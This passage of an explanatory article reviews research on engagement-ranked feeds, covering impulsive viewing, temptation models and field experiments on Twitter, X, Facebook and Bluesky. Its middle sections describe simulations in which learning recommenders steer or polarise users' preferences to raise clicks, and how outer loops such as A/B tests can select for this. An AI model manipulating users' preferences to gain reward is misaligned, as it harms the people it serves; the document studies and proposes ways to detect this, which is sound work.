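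The model assumes people know how a visit will turn out on average, so they quit once the app stops being worth opening. Real people may not know this, since participants in the phone experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. If people also underestimate how long each visit will last, they may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, and the company won't see the sudden drop in use that would otherwise reveal the problem. The model also leaves out habits, which could make quitting even harder.

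#### Signs a company could look for

A company can't tell from session length which of these situations it is in, but under the model, other evidence can help. If users report less satisfaction after longer sessions, many of them are probably staying on impulse. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, those who stay away may have decided the app isn't worth opening.

A company could also insert a reminder to take a break, which gives users who are only there on impulse a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues derived these tests from the model but did not run them on a real platform.

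Simply turning off autoplay may not put the reflective self in charge if the app shows a page of thumbnails instead. In an extended version of the model, the user scans $d$ options and picks any that appeals to the impulsive self. If each has probability $p$ of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^d$$

With $p = 0.2$, five thumbnails give a 67% chance of an impulsive choice, and ten give 89%. More options also make it likelier that one is really good, so the best number depends on the content. Choosing the number that maximises engagement will often give the user too many options, and sometimes too few.

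### Temptation and the alternatives

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask a different question. They look at what people choose to watch, where Kleinberg and colleagues look at how long people stay. Each option has some enrichment $u$, meaning the value a person really gets from it, and some temptation $v$, meaning its immediate pull. The person picks the option with the highest score:

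$$\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to enrichment. The options include whatever she could be doing away from the platform, which makes a large difference to what the platform should recommend.

The following example uses situations from the paper with invented numbers. The user gives enrichment a weight of 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
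| Lecture | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If her alternative is gambling, the platform should recommend the science show. She would choose it over gambling and get 5, while the cat video would get her only 1. If the platform recommended the lecture, she would gamble instead, because gambling has the higher score, and get nothing. If her alternative is revision, the platform should recommend the lecture, because she won't watch it and will go back to her revision, which gets her 9. She would watch the science show and get only 5. A company that counts minutes would record the lecture recommendation as a failure.

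Extra recommendations can make users worse off. A user might watch a science show if the platform recommends only that, but pick a less worthwhile cat video if it lists both. If people always chose what was best for them, a longer list would never hurt them, because they could ignore the worse options.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, if a platform knows all these values and how likely each alternative is, it should recommend whatever gives the user the most enrichment on average, including the times she turns the recommendation down. In simulations with 1,000 users, this rule did better than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When people's alternatives were mostly tempting and poor, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment because it kept people away from those worse alternatives. So an engagement-based feed may do some good for someone who would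 otherwise be gambling, even if its content is trivial.

The simulated users behave exactly as the model assumes, so the results don't show how much real people would gain. The researchers also used real film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site, but had to invent the records of which films people had been offered and turned down. They say their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people usually see a post before they can decide whether to look at it.

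### Which self to believe

If behaviour is a poor guide, a company could go by what users say they want, which an audit of Twitter found can differ from what their behaviour suggests. But stated preferences can also mislead. *Recommendation and Temptation* gives the example of one of its authors, who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* when Netflix still posted DVDs. The film lasts nearly four hours, and he returned it unwatched four months later. A study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, which Anwar and colleagues cite, found a similar gap between the films people queued and the order in which they watched them. People may ask for things because they want to be the sort of person who enjoys them, so a feed based on stated preferences might recommend many long films that nobody watches.

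The wish wasn't simply false, though. The author did watch the film in the end, on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

People can also answer hastily. Somebody who has just read an alarming article about screens may say they would like to use their phone 30% less without thinking about what they would give up. The time limits in the phone experiment are better evidence because people had to live with them. A passing whim would have worn off, but the effect of the limits held steady for the whole twelve weeks. However, most phones and large platforms already offer such limits, and few people use them. Allcott and colleagues attribute this partly to companies burying the limits in settings menus, but some people may also be content with how much they use their phones.

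Both mathematical models assume that the reflective self is the real one. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they are taking its side. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between the proposed system and one that maximises engagement. They predict that users would always pick the proposed system, because it serves the self that is choosing. For the same reason, the choice would prove little. A user may well choose differently over breakfast than at eleven at night, halfway through a video.

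The plan someone makes at breakfast is not always wiser than the choice she makes that evening. She may plan to study out of guilt, or because she thinks respectable people don't watch comedy on a weeknight. By nine o'clock she has learned how tired she is and how funny the programme is, but she doesn't yet feel how tired she will be the next day. Her judgement the next morning has the opposite bias, because she still has a headache but the fun is over. So people sometimes regret evenings that were worth having.

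Allcott and colleagues propose a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. An addictive feature is one that people use in the moment but would rather not have if they could choose in advance. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Both increase time spent, and the researchers say that courts and lawmakers need more research on how to tell them apart. The test still favours what people choose in advance over what they do in the moment, but they can base that choice on their experience of using the feature.

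The phone experiment also tested delays, which rely less on plans. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Someone who has to wait still decides that same evening, when she is just as tired, so she has the information she lacked when planning at breakfast. But she is deciding whether to use the app in a few minutes rather than immediately, so the pull of the next clip should be weaker. If she still chooses more time on Instagram despite the delay, she probably wants it.

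## Can a ranking algorithm learn to change its users?

Models of impulsive viewing usually treat people's tastes as fixed, but what people watch is one of the things that change them. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell drew wide attention to a worry about software that is rewarded for engagement over a long period. Such software can do better by finding what a person already likes, but also by making that person easier to please or predict. It might learn to change people through trial and error, without anyone programming it to do so.

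A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or responds to, caused by what the system showed them. Many such shifts are welcome, as when a music app plays someone jazz until she loves it. Russell worries that software may come to choose recommendations because of the shifts they produce. This is a stronger claim than that recommendations shift preferences, and it needs separate evidence.

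### Three rounds

To state the worry precisely, the user's preferences have to be part of the state, the situation in which the system makes its choice. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, set this out as follows. At time $t$ the user has preferences $u_t$, which belong to a wider internal state $z_t$. The system shows a list $s_t$, and the user picks an item $x_t$ from it. The engagement and the user's next state are

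$$r_t = u_t^{\top} x_t, \qquad z_{t+1} \sim P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$$

The list therefore affects both what the user does now and what the user will want next. The system observes only the user's choices, not $u_t$ itself.

Suppose a system can show one of two items in each of three rounds. Item A always earns 1. Item B earns 0.6 the first time, but the user acquires a taste for it, and it earns 1.5 each time after that.

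| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A once, then B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| B every time | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

A short-sighted system compares 1 with 0.6 and picks A in every round, so the taste for B never develops. A system that plans ahead picks B, even though this earns 0.4 less in the first round. If it discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round, it still picks B as long as $\gamma$ is above about 0.52.

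These sums don't measure whether the user benefits. Item B could be string quartets or conspiracy videos, and the totals would be the same. The 1.5 measures how the changed user responds, but the calculation doesn't count the change itself as good or bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, provided the user stayed engaged.

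### Steering simulated voters

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Clicks therefore depend on opinions that the system doesn't record, and its recommendations may change those opinions.

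Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when a system could raise its reward by changing users' opinions. They say a system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This definition doesn't require the software to have intentions, and somebody could in principle test whether a system meets it.

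One study tested this question on simulated users. Each user received 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Based on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own, the simulation raised users' chance of clicking posts from their own side each time they saw one from the other side, up to a maximum of 75%. Showing this user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one therefore loses an expected 0.3 clicks immediately, but helps raise the expected clicks from each later left-wing post by up to 0.35.

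Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to polarise users in a way that increased their later clicks. For left-wing users, roughly the first quarter of the posts were left-wing and centrist, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. For right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist user, whom partisan posts could not polarise, posts that suited his original tastes.

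The researchers wrote the polarising rule into the experiment, which shows that an ordinary learning method will find and use such a rule if one exists. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to reach the best strategy eventually, unlike the versions used on large platforms. Steering gained very little, since a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the source that had done best collected a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm learned to steer anyway. The same result suggests that a company in this position could forbid steering and lose almost no clicks.

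### Drift without a plan

Tastes can also drift when the system looks no further than the next click. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user whose interest in an item is a number $\mu$. In their simulation, the chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. If the user clicks, interest in the item rises by a small amount $\delta$, and if she ignores it, interest falls by $\delta$. On average, each showing changes her interest by

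$$\delta\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\mu}} - 1\right)$$

At $\mu = 1$ she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest grows by $0.46\delta$ per showing. At $\mu = -1$ it shrinks by the same amount. Mild likes and mild dislikes therefore both get stronger. The researchers prove that, under fairly weak conditions of this kind, if the system keeps showing an item forever, the user's interest in it will end up arbitrarily far from where it began.

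The way a system chooses items affects how fast a user's interests narrow. Researchers simulated several rankers, each choosing five items at a time. A ranker that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the favourites narrowed them faster than rankers that had to learn them by experimenting. Random choice was slowest, but it did not stop the drift. The ranker that narrowed interests fastest picked the items whose appeal grew most with each click, and it also collected the most clicks in the long run. Better prediction, which companies pursue for good reasons, therefore speeds up the loop. A steady supply of new items slows it, because no single item needs to appear very often.

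Simulations that use language models instead of equations to represent users show a similar pattern. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated film-watchers browsed a service that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate action and horror films higher and very different films lower. This is weak evidence about real viewers, because the language models may be repeating descriptions of human behaviour from their training data.

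A loop can also change what everybody sees without changing anyone's tastes. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform that ranks news by popularity, counting a click as 1 and a click followed by a like or share as $1+\eta$. People with extreme views share more than moderates. In an invented example, a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 2 shares, and an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 15 shares. With $\eta = 0$, the moderate article leads by 100 to 60. With $\eta = 5$, the extreme one leads by 135 to 110, so more people see it, and some of them share it in turn. In the model, raising $\eta$ increases engagement, polarisation and the average distance between what people read and the truth.

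Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" effectively raised $\eta$. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues found that after the switch, people who got political information online, and from Facebook in particular, moved towards the political extremes compared with those who didn't. These people were not randomly assigned to use Facebook, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Randomised experiments, which lasted about three months, found no significant change in attitudes.

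### How A/B tests can do the planning

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that a company can avoid Russell's worry by using only short-sighted rankers. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender can cause one by changing its readers' interests, or by driving away the readers it predicts badly. Either may improve its accuracy. A short-sighted program normally doesn't learn to do this because the benefit comes too late to count, so the researchers call the incentive "hidden".

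"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" tests whether programs trained only on immediate reward learn to influence their future conditions. In its experiment, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Programs trained to maximise only the current round's score learned to defect, as expected. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, cooperation often took over, even though nobody had changed the reward or told any program to look ahead. Programs that happened to cooperate had better scores when the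 outer loop compared them, so they were more likely to be copied.

The same thing happened in a toy news service with simulated readers. The outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The researchers had again designed the readers to be able to change, and the extra shift appeared only among programs that were already more than 60% accurate.

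A/B tests are also an outer loop. Suppose a company compares two short-sighted versions of its feed, and an engineering detail happens to make one of them show item B from the three-round example.

| Length of test | Version showing A | Version showing B | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| 2 rounds | 2.0 | 2.1 | B |
| 3 rounds | 3.0 | 3.6 | B |

If the test lasts two rounds or more, the company adopts the version that changes people's tastes, even though neither version calculated anything about the future. Longer tests expose tricks such as misleading thumbnails, which stop working once people catch on, but they also give new tastes time to develop and improve the test results. A measure such as 28-day retention therefore protects against such tricks but leaves more room for selecting versions that change tastes.

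Each person stays in one version throughout a test, so that version benefits from any tastes it creates. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This method, called context swapping, largely worked in the game but not in the news service. On a live platform, it would mean reshuffling users between versions every day, and the company could then no longer detect harms that build up slowly.

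The comparison with A/B tests has limits. The outer loop in these experiments ran many times and copied the programs directly, whereas companies test changes that people or software propose. Typical gains from A/B tests are also tiny. If most of the difference between two versions comes from better guesses about users' existing tastes, selection will only weakly favour the version that changes those tastes.

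### Predicting the shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate preference shifts before they release a new recommender. A company would first train a neural network on logs of what people were shown and what they chose, to infer their preferences and how these change. It could then run the new recommender on users simulated with that model and see how their preferences shift.

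It also needs a way to tell which shifts are worrying. The researchers choose some "safe shifts" and flag whatever departs far from them, without trying to define bad shifts directly. They use two baselines: the user's starting preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The score measures how engaging the items the user ended up choosing would have been under those baseline preferences.

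The researchers tested the idea on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. They made the simulated users more predictable when they had certain tastes, which gave a planning system an incentive to shift users toward those tastes.

| System | Engagement | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
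| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from items that users would have placed no value on at the start. The short-sighted system also changed users, but less. Adding the penalty reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both yardsticks. The penalty still worked when the system trained on the learned model of users instead of the true one.

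Neither yardstick is very satisfactory. Judging by starting tastes penalises a system when somebody learns to like something new. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons and would be badly served by a system tied to her old tastes. A random feed doesn't reflect how tastes develop naturally either, since people rarely find music by picking songs at random. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in total and in any single step, compared with a baseline that depends on the person's culture and stage of development. That is more flexible, but somebody still has to choose the baseline, and a parent, a company and a fifteen-year-old might choose very different ones.

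### Users who push back

Most of these simulated users simply absorb what they see. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who notice that their opinions are moving and click less. Leaving out the influence of friends, which the full model includes, a user's opinion after clicking on a recommendation $u$ becomes

$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

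where $x_0$ is her original opinion. If she doesn't click, the recommendation drops out and she moves back towards $x_0$. Suppose she starts at 0, the platform always recommends content at 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.4. If she clicks every time, her opinion settles at one third. If she then stops clicking, the remaining drift halves with every round.

A reactive user cuts her chance of clicking by a fixed factor whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her starting point, her chance of clicking falls to zero in the long run. Reacting this way can leave her better off if she cares enough about keeping her opinions. The platform does worse because, in the model, it earns money from clicks.

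This does limit steering, but only if the user remembers what she used to think and recognises the difference. People whose views change gradually often believe they have always held their current ones. The model also assumes that opinions return to where they were once the user stops clicking, which is plausible for a passing enthusiasm but less so for a political conversion. Even if she stops, friends who keep clicking can still shift her views.

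### The sleep reminder that kept people up

The best recent evidence from a live feed comes from a campaign meant to reduce use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video apps, with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the company had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

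The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, but the increase in total use had faded after about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity-related material for them to discover that they liked it, and that it adjusted when these users responded to the reminders. As evidence, they found that the mix of recommendations stayed different after the boost ended. The share of games, anime and sport rose, while that of books and cars fell. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos gained more than others. Live-stream viewing, which this ranker doesn't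 control, did not change.

On this account, the recommender found a demand that already existed, and nobody's tastes changed. Other explanations are possible. Recommendations of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if people had been missing celebrity entertainment. People who stayed up later for a week may have formed a habit, and they may prefer games late at night. The researchers argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix, but a new habit of watching at night could change the mix too. They also accept that the videos may have made some people fonder of the app in general.

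Whichever explanation is right, the company's campaign for more sleep led to weeks of extra late-night viewing that no one had chosen. Evaluating the campaign only while it ran would have shown the increase but not that it persisted. The researchers did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so some viewers may have been happy with the trade-off. The result also doesn't look like the planning Russell worries about, because use rose in the first week, so the recommender did not give up engagement early to gain more later.

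### What would count as evidence

All the demonstrations of software steering preferences used simulated users, whose creators decided how their preferences could change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the real extent of such influence had yet to be measured, and they acknowledged choosing a setting that would reward steering. Steering is harder in live systems because tastes change slowly and for many reasons, so software can't easily connect a visit next month with a video shown today. However, large platforms have enormous numbers of users to learn from, and some already train recommenders to bring people back sooner.

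An experiment could show whether a feed changes its users' tastes or only what they are offered. The company running the feed would give similar groups of people different feeds for a month, then offer everyone the same selection. If the groups still chose differently, the feeds had probably changed what they wanted. Repeating the comparison after a month on a neutral feed would show whether the change lasted.

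Steering that looks deliberate should also show up in the logs as repeated recommendations of items that people are unlikely to click, after which those people become more responsive to something else. In the political simulation, this happened only to users whose opinions could change. Recommenders also show unpromising items to learn what people like, but this is no longer necessary once they can predict a person's tastes with confidence, so low-scoring items that continued after that point would be suspicious. A company could then apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test by retraining the system on simulated users whose tastes cannot change and checking whether it still made the same recommendations. The reliability of the result would depend on how closely the simulation matched real users.

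A short-sighted ranker shaped by years of A/B tests could steer users and still pass both of these checks, because the selection happens in the tests, outside the ranker. To detect this, a company would have to compare the versions it kept with those it rejected. If the kept versions had regularly shifted people's tastes more than the rejected ones, the tests would have been selecting for steering. The company would need to measure tastes during each test and keep the results for rejected versions.

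## What changes when people are given a differently ranked feed?

Simulated users change only in the ways their designers allow, so researchers have also given real people different feeds. An audit compares what two feeds would show the same person on the same day. An experiment randomly assigns people to use one feed or the other for days or months, so it can show whether the feed changes them.

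### What engagement ranking adds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then read the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

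The tweets the algorithm picked were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary. If anger followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations each.

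The tweets the algorithm selected made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier, and the political ones made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the party they opposed. Readers also felt slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the algorithm favoured tweets that stirred up feelings in general.

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, users rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher than the chronological feed, by 0.06, and they rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

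Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar conflict between X's feed and its users' values. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts by the accounts these people followed, and checked which of those posts the "For You" feed promoted.

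On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the feed promoted. The feed favoured posts about security, tradition and following rules over posts about caring and concern for others. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

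Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Since X has weighted replies far more heavily than likes, people who argue with posts they dislike may cause the feed to show them more of those posts. This explanation needs better evidence, because the researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, few of them replies. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures don't support such a broad claim, since this wasn't true of likes and reposts.

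### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have shown. They scored roughly twenty tweets per person, giving each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they didn't mind and −1 if they didn't want it, then kept the ten highest-scoring. This feed was less angry and partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier.

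The alternative feed was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents, and less hostile almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. A left-wing reader would have seen fewer right-wing attacks on the left, but about as many left-wing attacks on the right. Such a feed could become an echo chamber, in which people mostly hear views they already hold.

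A small change largely solved this problem. Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A real platform would also choose from millions of posts instead of twenty, so it might find polite posts by opponents that people would be happy to read.

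Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein told Stanford University that the extension might do little more than echo people's tastes.

### The 2020 election experiments

An audit can't show whether months of angrier posts change people's opinions. In autumn 2020, academics working with Meta tested this with more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They switched some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for about three months around the American presidential election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change.

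In related experiments, researchers removed reshared posts from some people's feeds, showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources, and hid political advertisements from others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists all three changes as having no effect on political attitudes either.

These experiments were large enough that they probably would have detected any large effect of the changes they tested. But critics have objected to their timing. Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed used for comparison may have been milder than usual. Many voters had also made up their minds by then. The participants had already used ranked feeds for years, so the experiments could only show what happens when people stop using them.

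### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one and the reverse. In 2023 X let users choose between the two, and about a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people finished the experiment.

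People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their opinions became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also became more hostile to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The conservative shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

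People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back in the liberal direction. Their change on the same index was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, because this comparison included three times as many people as the other.

Gauthier and colleagues compared the posts in the two feeds to find out why. The ranked feed was 20% more likely to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal ones. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. After a few weeks of the ranked feed, some people had started following conservative activists. Given the accounts they now followed, a chronological feed would have shown these participants 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched to the ranked feed.

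People who switch from a ranked feed to a chronological one still follow the same accounts. Someone who found her favourite activists through the ranked feed will still see their posts, so she has little reason to change her opinions. This may be why the 2020 experiments found no change in opinions.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default, and react more strongly to the same posts. The difference between the two directions remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

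### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts on X, whereas switching someone to a chronological feed changes many things at once. They used a language model to check political posts for eight warning signs, including support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

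The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. A browser extension then moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Of the 1,256 people who finished, about three quarters said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.5 points colder than theirs. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. According to the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025), two points is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party change in three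 years.

The effect is only two degrees on a hundred-degree scale, though that comparison makes it sound large. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of about the same size, which makes the finding more credible. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

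Participants also reported their emotions in short surveys inside the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. By the final survey, the groups' emotions did not differ significantly.

The effect of the less hostile feed on engagement with X is less clear. In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which describes the published study, people with the less hostile feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Any drop in engagement was small, but small drops matter to companies that adopt changes for gains of a tenth of a percent.

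### Three feeds on Bluesky

Most researchers have to alter a company's ranking from outside, but the social network Bluesky lets anyone build a feed. William Brady and colleagues built three and assigned each of 2,000 American users to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

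According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts. This underestimate could matter if people copy behaviour they think others accept, but the feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared during the eight-week study.

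After the election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based one. This is evidence that a feed can be made less toxic without making it less enjoyable. But Bluesky's users lean left, and people who enjoy a feed more don't necessarily spend more time on it.

### Five rankings for six months

The longest of these experiments changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues tested five ways of ranking posts, three chosen from a competition they held for new rankings and two of their own. A browser extension applied one of the five to each person's feeds on all three platforms, except in a control group, which kept the normal feeds. The sample was 9,386 people.

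The rankings used language models in different ways:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.
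- **Add News** inserted reports from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

On average, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If polarisation followed a bell curve, the average person with a new ranking would be less polarised than about 51% of the control group. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Add News and the ranking that also moved toxic posts down had the clearest effects, with reductions of 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations.

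An effect this small could be partly due to chance, especially as polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers tested. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi's team found with a different method. The researchers found no improvement in wellbeing, empathy for the other party or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. They also found no change in support for political violence.

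The new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but raised time on X by 19 seconds. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing feed is not always the one that keeps people longest, so a company need not lose anything by offering a better one. Some people may instead have moved from Facebook to X, since the extension changed all three platforms at once.

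Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both put unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds and may have displaced posts they liked. Add News reduced polarisation the most but was also among the least pleasant to use.

In another browser-extension experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. As a result, people engaged less and what they wrote became less toxic. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. People might therefore use a platform less if it removed such posts, even if most of them were glad the posts were gone.

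| Study | People and length | Comparison | Main effects | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues (audit) | 806 Twitter users, one snapshot each | Engagement ranking with chronological | Anger in tweets +0.47 SD; feelings about opposing party −0.17 SD | Not measured |
| Meta experiments, 2020 | Over 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Chronological with ranked | Different political content; no detectable change in attitudes | Time spent fell |
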